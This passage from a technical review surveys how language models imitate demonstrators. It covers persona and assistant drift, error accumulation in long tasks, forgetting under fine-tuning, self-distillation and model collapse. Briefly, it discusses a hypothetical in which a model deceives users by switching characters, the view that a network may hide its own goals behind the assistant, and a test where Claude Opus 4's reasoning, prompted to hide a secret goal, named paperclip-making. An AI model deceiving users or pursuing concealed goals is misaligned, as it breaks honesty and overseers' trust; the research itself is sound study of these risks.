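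Some behavior fits the simulator account less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues think the model tried and failed to portray a consistent character, as an actor might when given contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but it makes the account harder to refute, since almost any behavior unlike a person's could count as a failed portrayal.

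### How much the character explains

The most direct test of whether the trained model still predicts text faithfully uses text outside the Assistant's turn. In a message written for the test, a user offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a simple probability problem if a coin landed heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect appeared across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped which side of the coin led to which task. The pretrained model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

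A real user's coin would land on heads half the time, so the trained model imitates users less accurately than the pretrained model did. Training one character changed what the model wrote for another. In other cases, the trained model still behaves like the pretrained predictor. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook and continued with the file's technical data.

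Marks and colleagues leave open how completely the character explains what a model does. They set out a range of views, including these:

| View | What shapes the output besides the character | Is it enough to understand the character? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A neutral prediction engine, perhaps with simple filters | Yes, apart from errors in the simulation |
| Router | A simple learned mechanism that decides which character speaks | Not always |
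| Masked "shoggoth" (a fictional alien creature) | The network's own goals, for which the character is a disguise | No |

The coin test rules out a pure predictor but doesn't show which of these views is right. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters.

A hypothetical example shows how the router view could matter. A model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole deceives the user even though Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, so someone who studied only the characters would miss the deception.

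Marks and colleagues expect that a lot more training after the prediction stage could make the account less accurate, because it gives a network more opportunity to learn behavior that doesn't come from any character. They didn't notice this in 2025, when such training grew substantially.

### Who the demonstrator is

If a prompt describes a type of person, such as a retired nurse writing to her sister, the demonstrator is everyone who might have written the text that follows, weighted by their share of the training text. Fidelity is well defined here as a match between the distribution of the model's rollouts and that of real continuations. But some of these writers are novelists writing letters for fictional nurses, so a model may be faithful to its data and still portray real nurses poorly.

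When a language model simulates a named person, the demonstrator is real and has some probability of writing any given text in each situation. Fidelity to that person is therefore well defined even in situations they have never faced, but the training text doesn't determine what they would write there. Barnes makes a similar point about an expensive experiment that nobody has run. A model asked for the result may predict what people would have made up, because an invented result is the most likely way for such a text to have entered the data. For a famous person, the data also contain parodies and misquotations. For someone who has published little, the model has to rely on text by people who seem similar. The practical test, which is possible only if the person keeps writing, is to compare the model's probabilities with their new work.

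An invented assistant has no demonstrator whose behavior defines how likely each possible reply should be. People write some of the example answers used in training, and researchers can measure how closely the model matches those writers. Training on rewards only scores the model's replies. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character the company wants, so researchers can check whether the model conforms to it, but the description doesn't assign a probability to every possible reply. The assistant also draws on what the pretraining text contains about AI. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover.

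## Measured drift in long language-model rollouts

In slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that language models that write one token at a time are "doomed". If every token has the same probability e of being a fatal error, an answer of H tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ᴴ.

This is also the chance of an error-free run in the chain example, so a model with e = 0.001 gets 37% of 1,000-token answers right.

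Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, spell out two premises behind the formula. The accuracy of each step is constant and independent of the other steps, and the model never corrects itself, so one error ruins the task. They also solve the formula for the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e), which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Under LeCun's premises, a gain of less than one percentage point can therefore make this length ten times as long.

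Without the first premise, the result can be completely different, because errors may cluster in a few runs, as in the example of driving in fog. If all the errors fall on 2% of prompts, a model gets at least 98% of its answers right, however long the answers are.

Self-correction can slow or stop the decline in accuracy. If a model repairs 99% of its errors, the formula applies with e = 0.00001. Accuracy still falls exponentially, but a hundred times more slowly, reaching 37% at 100,000 tokens. If every error is repairable, accuracy eventually levels off. For example, a model that goes off track with probability 0.001 per step and gets back on track with probability 0.1 per step spends about 1% of a long run off track.

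### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tested how accuracy changes over the course of a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

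The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

Sinha and colleagues also measured the accuracy of single turns, counting an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy also fell over the run. To find out why, they wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and tested the models at turn 100. After a history with no errors, larger models did better, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the less accurate even these models became.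 They call this self-conditioning. It fits the idea that a model trained to predict text learns that errors tend to be followed by more errors.

Self-conditioning can't cause the first error in a run, because the history contains no errors until then. It therefore doesn't affect LeCun's formula, in which the first error ruins the answer, or explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early. It matters in tasks where a model can recover from an error or an answer can be partly right.

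Thinking before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning were as accurate at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all wrong as when they were correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed rather than to continue the text plausibly, and because the models drop their earlier reasoning from the context. Showing an ordinary model only its most recent turns also helped, but this works only if the older turns don't matter. Asking models to check their earlier answers was less effective, because the checks filled the context and contained new mistakes.

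Thinking also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models could not reliably add up more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176 numbers at 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean one error in about 10,000 steps.

The team also read annotated records of failed agent runs on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. In such tasks, however, it is often debatable which step was wrong.

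### Different errors within one task

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that a single error rate can hide large differences. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, 400 ledger records, one at a time. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

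In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the count was never wrong. The error rate for copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, but the error rate for recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. This is partly because the task gets harder, since a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier can reappear only late in the run. But the model also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 cases before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 cases afterwards. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, so self-conditioning can't fully explain it, although this comparison is based on only eight errors.

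He then inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record. The count went wrong in all 20 runs, while copying and adding did not get measurably worse. A list of the codes seen so far reduced the errors with duplicates but also made the count go wrong in every run.

Serval also tested whether the model could recover from a counting error. In runs without irrelevant text, he changed the count once, to a value 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value and had not corrected it 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

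Such reminders also kept the irrelevant text from disrupting the count. Over 200 steps, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without reminders, in none with a reminder before every message, and in 19 with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error did not reliably correct the count, which was never right again in 5 of 15 runs.

The reminders came from a program that always had the correct count, and a deployed system would need a similarly reliable source. The experiment also covers only one small model and one artificial task.

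### Time horizons of software agents

Software agents often get outside correction, because they can run their code and see whether it works. The evaluation organization METR measures how long a task these agents can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements of public models in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

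Long time horizons are hard to reconcile with LeCun's premises. If a task took an agent a million tokens, a 50% success rate would require fatal errors to occur only about once every 1.4 million tokens. It seems much more likely that agents make mistakes far more often and repair most of them.

A long time horizon doesn't show that a model is faithful to a demonstrator. The time people take to complete a task determines its difficulty rating, but the agent's score depends only on whether it completes the task. An agent may fix a bug in a way that no programmer would and still get full credit. The people timed are also not experts on the particular project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers, and notes that most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

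Models do worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff found none of them useful.

### Assigned characters

Open conversation often has no correct answers, so researchers measure whether a model stays in character. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds each. Every model and character received the same two sets of user messages, one of interview questions about the character and one of ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe. Another model graded each reply from 1 to 5 on the character's knowledge, style and consistency.

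All three grades fell over the conversation, but they fell more slowly with interview questions than with ordinary requests, perhaps because the interview questions kept bringing the character up. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved from the character's traits toward those of the same model with no character assigned. The conversations fit within the models' context windows, so the models still had the instruction throughout.

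Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared remedies for persona drift in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, using 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms. A two-sentence reminder reduced the rate of drift by 22% to 27%, and repeating the whole persona description reduced it by 35% to 38%. Intervening only after signs of drift appeared worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule.

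The most effective remedy reduced drift by 87%. It was an instruction that another model wrote based on which symptoms had become too weak or too strong. But this model received the same ratings that the researchers used to measure drift, so its instruction was in effect tailored to the measurement. The target was also the student's own behavior in the first four turns, so a student who was unrealistic in the same way throughout would have counted as perfectly stable.

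### The default assistant

A model can also drift from its default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They took the average of a model's internal activity while it answered as itself and subtracted the average while it played other roles. This gave them a direction that separates the assistant from other characters, and a reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual character.

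Other models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, and the tested models received no special instructions. The tested models stayed close to the assistant when the topic was coding or writing, but moved much further away in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. This suggests that the models mostly reacted to what users had just written, and that little drift built up from turn to turn.

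Lu and colleagues also tested a way to keep a model in its usual range. If h is the internal activity, v the assistant direction (with length 1) and τ the lowest position allowed, they replace

h with h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. If the position is 3 and τ is 5, this adds 2v and moves the position up to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. In two models, the method reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. However, the prompts in this test told the model to play a harmful character from the start. For drift in the course of a conversation, the evidence that the method works comes from individual case studies.

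In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined a far longer run, a real coding session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. They copied the conversation at 12 points, asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3. An answer like "I don't have preferences" counted as typical of an assistant, and naming a favorite counted as drift. For comparison, each model also answered after meaningless filler text of the same length.

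Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the largest average drop was 0.83, and one model scored 0.15 higher. In tests on 57 sessions, the drift was already there at the first point measured and didn't grow afterwards. Replacing older parts of the conversation with a summary, as coding tools do when the context fills up, made almost no difference.

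The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, the main judge's scores for Claude Sonnet 5 fell by an average of 0.165 points, but in a comparison of five judges, scores fell with some and rose with others.

A short reminder brought almost all models close to the top score, including those that had hardly drifted. But the reminder told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, which is roughly the answer the judge rewarded. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions caused about as much drift as the session itself. Claude had written the assistant's side of the session, so most of the 23 models were continuing another model's text. The results therefore show much more about how models answer after a long technical conversation than about how a model's own deviations build up.

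Sinha and colleagues' method of editing the history could separate the two. If researchers rewrote a model's earlier replies to be fully in character and the drift disappeared, the original replies would be the cause. If the drift remained, the cause would be the user's messages or the length of the conversation.

### Models talking to each other

When two models talk to each other, no person brings the conversation back on course. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. Every debate on a given topic began with the same opening statement. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, and compared where the debates ended.

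Debates between copies of a model started out similar, then moved toward an area typical of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar areas, as did conversations in which neither side had a position to defend.

Their main measure of how separate these areas are is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between the endpoints of model A and those of its nearest neighbor B by A's own spread. But that average always equals

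spread of A + spread of B + squared distance between the two centers,

so the result can never be below 1, which is the threshold they use. Two models with the same center and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

When different models talked to each other, some were influenced more than others. A score of 0 means a model ends up where it does with a copy of itself, and 1 means it reaches its partner's usual endpoint. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.27. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more often too. A different partner therefore changes where a model drifts, but Ko and Geiping did not look for a way to prevent drift.

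### Simulated speakers and real ones

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) compared simulated speakers with real people, using 1.7 million words of recordings from a court of appeals, a school board and a district council. Some models received only a description of each speaker and sample quotes, while others also trained on the transcripts. The models then simulated whole meetings, with each participant speaking in turn.

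The researchers measured fidelity by training a classifier on the real transcripts to recognize who was speaking, then applying it to the simulated speech. This table shows how the share of correctly recognized turns changed from the first tenth of a meeting to the last. The action labels mark what a speaker is doing, such as proposing a motion.

| Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Prompted, with action labels | Fine-tuned, with action labels |
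|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.18 | −0.05 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.12 | +0.08 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | −0.04 | −0.09 | +0.01 | −0.03 |

With GPT and Qwen, prompted speakers became harder to recognize, while fine-tuned speakers lost much less or became easier to recognize. With LLaMA, fine-tuning didn't help. The standard errors range from 0.02 to 0.16, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A second measure, of whether a turn could plausibly have come from the intended speaker, rose over the meeting for every fine-tuned model. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that this is because the models were trained on turns that followed earlier dialogue, which the start of a simulation lacks.

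The clearer benefit of fine-tuning was higher overall fidelity. The classifier recognized 20% to 33% of fine-tuned turns, compared with 11% to 20% of prompted ones, so even the best simulated speakers were recognizable in only a third of their turns. The models' context held only the last 1,024 tokens of each meeting, so the experiment can't show how a long history of their own text would have affected them.

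In a separate test, people who saw a real and a simulated excerpt side by side picked the real one 45.5% of the time. But each excerpt was four turns long, too short for drift to show.

### What the scores compare

These studies all use the word "drift" or something close to it, but they measure it against different things:

| Study | What later behavior is compared with |
|---|---|
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | A fictional character, and the same model without a character |
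| Leins and colleagues | The same model's first four turns |
| Lu and colleagues | The same model's usual activity as an assistant |
| Ding and colleagues | The same model after meaningless text |
| Ko and Geiping | The same model in debate with a copy of itself |
| Merrill and Srivastava | The recorded speech of the people it simulates |

Only the last comparison involves a real demonstrator, and its classifier uses a fixed profile of how each person speaks. Real people change during a long conversation as they tire, lose patience or relax. Suppose a school board member asks a question in 30% of her turns early in a meeting and in 10% near the end. A simulation that stays at 30% has not drifted by most of these measures, but it no longer matches her by the end. One that falls to 10% is faithful in this respect, although the change would count as drift if its later turns were compared with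 its own early ones.

A better test would compare the simulated speaker with the real one at the same stage of many meetings. It would need many recordings of the same person, because a single meeting shows only one way it could have gone.

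## What repeated updates do to a cloned policy

Drift across updates begins when a finished imitator receives further training, for instance on a new task. The old behavior changes even when the new data contains no examples of it. Researchers call this forgetting and usually measure it as a drop in scores on other tasks. For an imitator, the more important measure is how far its probabilities have moved from the demonstrator's in the old situations, but few studies report it.

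### How new examples change old behavior

A network uses the same weights in many situations, so training it on one can change its behavior in others. Suppose an imitator begins 60% of its letters with "Hi" and 40% with "Hello", whether it writes to friends or to colleagues. Let its log-odds of "Hi" be b + f for friends and b + c for colleagues. Further training on letters to colleagues that all begin with "Hello" lowers b and c equally, because both have the same effect on the loss. When the share of "Hi" to colleagues has fallen to 2.7%, its log-odds have dropped by 4, so b has dropped by 2. The drop in b also lowers the share of "Hi" to friends from 60% to 17%, although the new data include no letters to friends.

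Pomerleau's buffer of old road scenes protected ALVINN against the same effect. Keeping old examples in the training set counteracts weight changes from new examples that would worsen performance on the old ones.

### Why the source of the new text matters

If a model samples an action a with probability π(a) and then trains to make that sample more probable, the average push on its weights is

Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = 0,

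because the probabilities always sum to 1. (∇ stands for the direction in which the weights would have to change to raise a quantity fastest.) A model's own fresh samples therefore move it only by chance, or through whatever selects among them, such as a reward for correct answers. Text from another source follows different probabilities q(a), and the average push is Σ q(a) ∇log π(a). This vanishes only when the model fits the source as well as it can, including wording and layout that have nothing to do with the task.

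Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its usual words 50% of the time, correctly in a textbook's words 2% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers and cloning the textbook both produce a model that is always right. The KL divergence from the original (with the updated model first) is −ln 0.52 = 0.65 for the filtered model and −ln 0.02 = 3.9 for the clone. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that filtering a model's samples this way always gives the closest distribution that never fails. They also prove that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest successful policy, but only if the available policies form a convex set, which a neural network's policies generally don't.

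Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) taught Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters one task at a time and measured the average drop in performance on other tasks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task without a noticeable drop elsewhere, whereas cloning answers from a 70-billion-parameter model caused severe forgetting. Cloning correct answers that the model itself had written before training also caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain on the new task.

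This last result is surprising because those answers are the filtered samples that should keep the model close to its starting point. It probably happens because, after a few updates, the answers are no longer samples from the current model, and repeated passes push it toward those particular texts. Consistent with this, generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting.

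Others explain the difference by the direction of KL divergence, but the direction alone doesn't determine which method forgets more. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), cloning minimizes forward KL and reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL. Reverse KL penalizes missing behavior less, which could make reinforcement learning forget more. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reverse KL did lose more of the overlap with the old behavior when the learner was a single bell curve (0.70, compared with 0.64 for forward KL). When the learner had two bell curves, one already covering the old behavior, reverse KL lost almost nothing and forward KL lost 0.12.

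### Distance from the original model as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They varied the training settings across dozens of runs to compare methods at equal success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on earlier tasks almost unchanged, while cloning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

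To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a small network that had learned to recognize clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. They then trained the network further on the digits alone. The KL divergence between the original and updated networks, measured only on digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

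A network trained to clone labels that were always correct but otherwise as close as possible to the original network's answers forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the training target affects forgetting more than the algorithm does.

The predictor requires no old data, but it is a correlation, and the team doesn't know what causes it. The correlation can't hold for every architecture. In the letter example, if b were fixed and only c could change, letters to colleagues could change completely without affecting letters to friends.

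### Self-distillation from new demonstrations

An imitator seldom has a reward to train on, only further demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt to turn demonstrations into a form of on-policy distillation. Their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), works as follows:

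1. Take a question and a demonstrated answer to it.
2. Give the student only the question, and let it write its own answer.
3. Give the teacher the question and the demonstration, with an instruction to answer in its own words. The teacher is the same model, except that its weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.
4. Move the student's probabilities toward the teacher's along the student's answer, update the average, and continue with the next question.

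On tool-use problems, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 42%, and the teacher, given the demonstration, solved all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by cloning. When one model was trained on three skills in sequence, SDFT preserved the earlier skills, while cloning lost each skill soon after training moved to the next.

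Cloning can degrade behavior that the demonstrations don't show. In one test, a reasoning model was trained on medical demonstrations that contained answers but no reasoning. Cloning them cut the model's average output from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens and its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Training with SDFT instead gave an average output of 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

SDFT takes about four times as long as cloning, and it did worse than cloning with a 3-billion-parameter model, which learned too little from examples in its prompt. The student also picks up phrases such as "Based on the text…" from a teacher whose prompt includes a text. More importantly for imitation, SDFT trains the model to answer as it would after reading the demonstration, so the model stays closer to its old behavior partly because it copies the new demonstrator less exactly.

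### When self-distillation forgets more

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested a related method called SDPO, in which the teacher sees a correct solution. They compared it with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that gives each whole answer one score relative to other answers to the same question. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model learned four subjects in sequence. The table gives its average score in percent on ten tests covering these subjects, logic and general knowledge:

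| After training on | GRPO | SDPO, fixed teacher | SDPO, teacher moves 5% toward the student per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Science | 66.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| Tool use | 69.1 | 59.0 | below 0.1 |
| Coding | 69.9 | 52.6 | below 0.1 |

With a fixed teacher, self-distillation learned mathematics and science faster than GRPO but then lost much of the gain. With a moving teacher, the model collapsed and endlessly repeated the command for drawing a box around a final answer, which the mathematics and science prompts had asked for but the tool-use prompts did not. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop in which the student writes the command, the teacher (partly an average of recent students) makes it more probable, and the next update strengthens it again.

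They also prove that a teacher that sees a solution generally moves the student further than necessary. Suppose a model uses two equally good methods half the time each, and the solution shown to the teacher always uses the first. If the teacher uses the first method 90% of the time, the student moves to 90% as well, at a KL divergence of 0.37 from where it started. Training with a reward for correct answers would not favor either method, so the split would not need to change.

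### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the disagreement comes from what each method is compared with. The SDFT experiments show less forgetting than cloning, and the SDPO experiments show more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which can both be true. In the one model on which Wang and colleagues also tested cloning, the average score started at 51.6. After three subjects, it was 71.8 with GRPO, 11.6 with SDPO and zero with cloning.

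SDPO also ran with a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, so some of its extra drift may reflect larger updates. The severity of the decline varied by model. An Olmo model that started at 46.0 ended at 45.6 after SDPO training on the same four subjects, while GRPO training raised it to 59.9.

A method can also forget less because it learns less. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) compared SDFT with cloning on four models. SDFT scored lower on the new tasks in all four, by 2 to 29 points on average. After training on tool use, it retained old abilities better in three of them, by 2.0 to 3.4 points. In the most extreme case, a Llama model's average score on old abilities did not drop, but its accuracy at tool use fell from 53% to 35%. Zhu and colleagues also tried a variant in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities on the recorded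 answer rather than on an answer the student wrote. This variant learned more than cloning on average but retained at most 0.8 points more, which suggests that most of SDFT's better retention came from training on the student's own text.

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, give conditions under which self-distillation causes no forgetting. They model reasoning as a route through a network of steps, most of them routine and a few decisive. The teacher receives a hint that names only the decisive steps of a correct route, so self-distillation changes the student's probabilities only at those steps. Cloning changes them at every step of the route, which overwrites the old task wherever the old and new tasks take different routine steps from the same point. If 70% of the old task's correct routes contain such a conflict, and all routes are equally probable, enough cloning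 cuts the old task's success rate to about 30% of what it was.

The guarantee assumes that related tasks never require different decisive steps at the same place. It also assumes that the original model already handles the routine steps well, because self-distillation doesn't correct the mistakes it still makes on them. In a test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned algebra and then probability, self-distillation preserved algebra but cloning did not. However, Uemura and Suzuki let the hint change the teacher only where the student had gone wrong, and only up to a KL divergence of 0.1. SDPO trains on the teacher's probabilities throughout the answer, so the two results don't contradict each other.

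An experiment could settle more of this by using the same prompts for cloning, self-distillation and reinforcement learning, tuning the learning rate for each, and comparing them at equal success on the new task. For imitation, it should also measure divergence on the old situations, because even GRPO's 8-point gain would count as drift in a faithful copy of a demonstrator who scores 61.6%.

### When an imitator's outputs become its training data

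Both reinforcement learning and self-distillation add outside information to the model's own samples. Without it, chance errors accumulate. Suppose an imitator is a normal distribution, and each generation consists of refitting it to 100 of its own samples. The standard maximum-likelihood fit measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which on average gives 99/100 of the true variance. Expected variance therefore shrinks by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations it is

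0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

of the original. Most runs end lower than this, because a few with unusually large variance raise the average. The median is about 13%. The mean also wanders, typically by 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

Rare behavior disappears first. If a writer uses the spelling "alright" one time in 100, a sample of 100 choices has a 37% chance of containing no example. An imitator refitted to the frequencies in a sample without "alright" would never write it again, and neither would its successors.

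Shumailov and others demonstrated this effect, which they call model collapse, in language models in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Quality fell over the generations, but much less when they kept a tenth of the original text in every training set.

Gerstgrasser and others replied the same year that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. If every generation's samples join a growing collection that includes the original data, the error stays bounded. In the normal example, the expected variance after k generations is then

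(1 − 1/100) × (1 − 1/400) × (1 − 1/900) × … × (1 − 1/(100k²))

times the original, which never falls below 98.4%. The share of original data still shrinks toward zero. The fit survives because each new batch is a smaller part of the collection than the one before.

This requires a training set that keeps growing. When Kazdan and others later kept all the data but trained each generation on a fixed-size selection from it, quality declined slowly. A bounded error can also still limit a model. Dohmatob and others proved for a regression problem that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Anyone who updates an imitator on its own conversations should therefore at least record which words came from the demonstrator and which from the model.

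### What each safeguard preserves

| Safeguard | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying demonstrations during updates | The demonstrator's actions in recorded situations | Other situations can still drift |
| KL penalty toward the original policy | The original imitator, including its mistakes | Protects mainly the situations in which it applies |
| Separate adapters (small sets of added weights) | The original imitator exactly, while the adapter is off | Something has to decide when to turn it on |
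| Periodic recloning from all demonstrations | The demonstrator, as well as cloning can | Costs a full training run and discards anything learned without demonstrations |

Replay and recloning are the only safeguards here that use the demonstrator's behavior. The other two preserve a copy of it, so they can't correct errors the copy had before the update. Replay works even in the normal-distribution example, where the expected variance settles at 98.7% of the original if every training set contains the 100 original samples and 100 new ones from the latest model.

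In experiments by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning gave a similar balance of learning and forgetting with and without a KL penalty, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The penalty's effect also depends on which policy it measures divergence from. Suppose an imitator steers with normally distributed noise, and each update shifts its average steering angle by a tenth of a standard deviation. The divergence from the previous version is only 0.005 each time. But after 100 shifts in the same direction, the divergence from the original is 50, because it grows with the square of the distance. A penalty on divergence from the latest version would allow this, and strong optimization can exploit even a penalty on divergence from the original.

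Adapters may reduce forgetting even while they are active. Biderman and others found in 2024 that using adapters to train a model to code caused less forgetting than updating all its weights.

Attempts to restore lost abilities after training have only partly succeeded. Shenfeld and colleagues first cloned the new demonstrations and then distilled from the original model on general prompts, but this did not fully restore the old abilities. Wang and colleagues averaged the weights from before and after SDPO training on mathematics. This raised the score on difficult science questions from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original 62.9%, but lowered the score on competition mathematics from 56.4% to 51.7%.

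Most deployed agents avoid the problem by not updating their weights. Coding agents such as Claude Code can keep lessons in text files that people can edit and the model reads in later sessions. Deleting the files restores the earlier policy exactly. But models handle large amounts of interrelated detail poorly when it is only in their context.

Some companies update the weights of deployed models. The company behind the coding tool Cursor has trained its Composer model by reinforcement learning on real users' sessions, with updates as often as every five hours. At that pace, a safety test from before release is weak evidence about the version running a week later, so developers need to repeat their tests on a fixed set of situations and keep earlier weights in case they need to revert. One proposal is to run the original model alongside the updated one and switch to the original once the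 divergence between them, summed over a rollout, passes a limit. With an average divergence of 0.01 per token and a limit of 5, the switch would happen after about 500 tokens.

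## Whether a fixed imitator can copy a demonstrator who keeps learning

Someone who starts a new job writes differently after six months, partly because of what they have learned there. An imitator meant to act as they would over those months has to copy that learning too. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability because their weights stay fixed after training and a new conversation normally starts with no memory of the last one.

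In the 2026 essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that imitation can't teach a model to keep learning. He thinks a language model is good at imitating a man called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of introductory category theory (a branch of mathematics). But he argues that it can't imitate how Joe changes as he learns, at least not in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years building a field that the training text doesn't cover.

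### The argument

Byrnes's main example is a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, trained to predict the recorded moves of a deep Q network that is learning the Atari game Breakout. A deep Q network learns by trial and error. It starts with random weights, and a fixed rule keeps changing them so that it better predicts which moves lead to points. After training, the transformer plays alone with its weights frozen. A real learning algorithm can keep improving over the next ten million moves until it plays far better than anything in the recording, but Byrnes doesn't expect the transformer to do this.

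The argument has four premises:

1. The demonstrator's learning changes its weights over a great many steps, and later steps build on earlier ones.
2. The imitator's weights are fixed after training.
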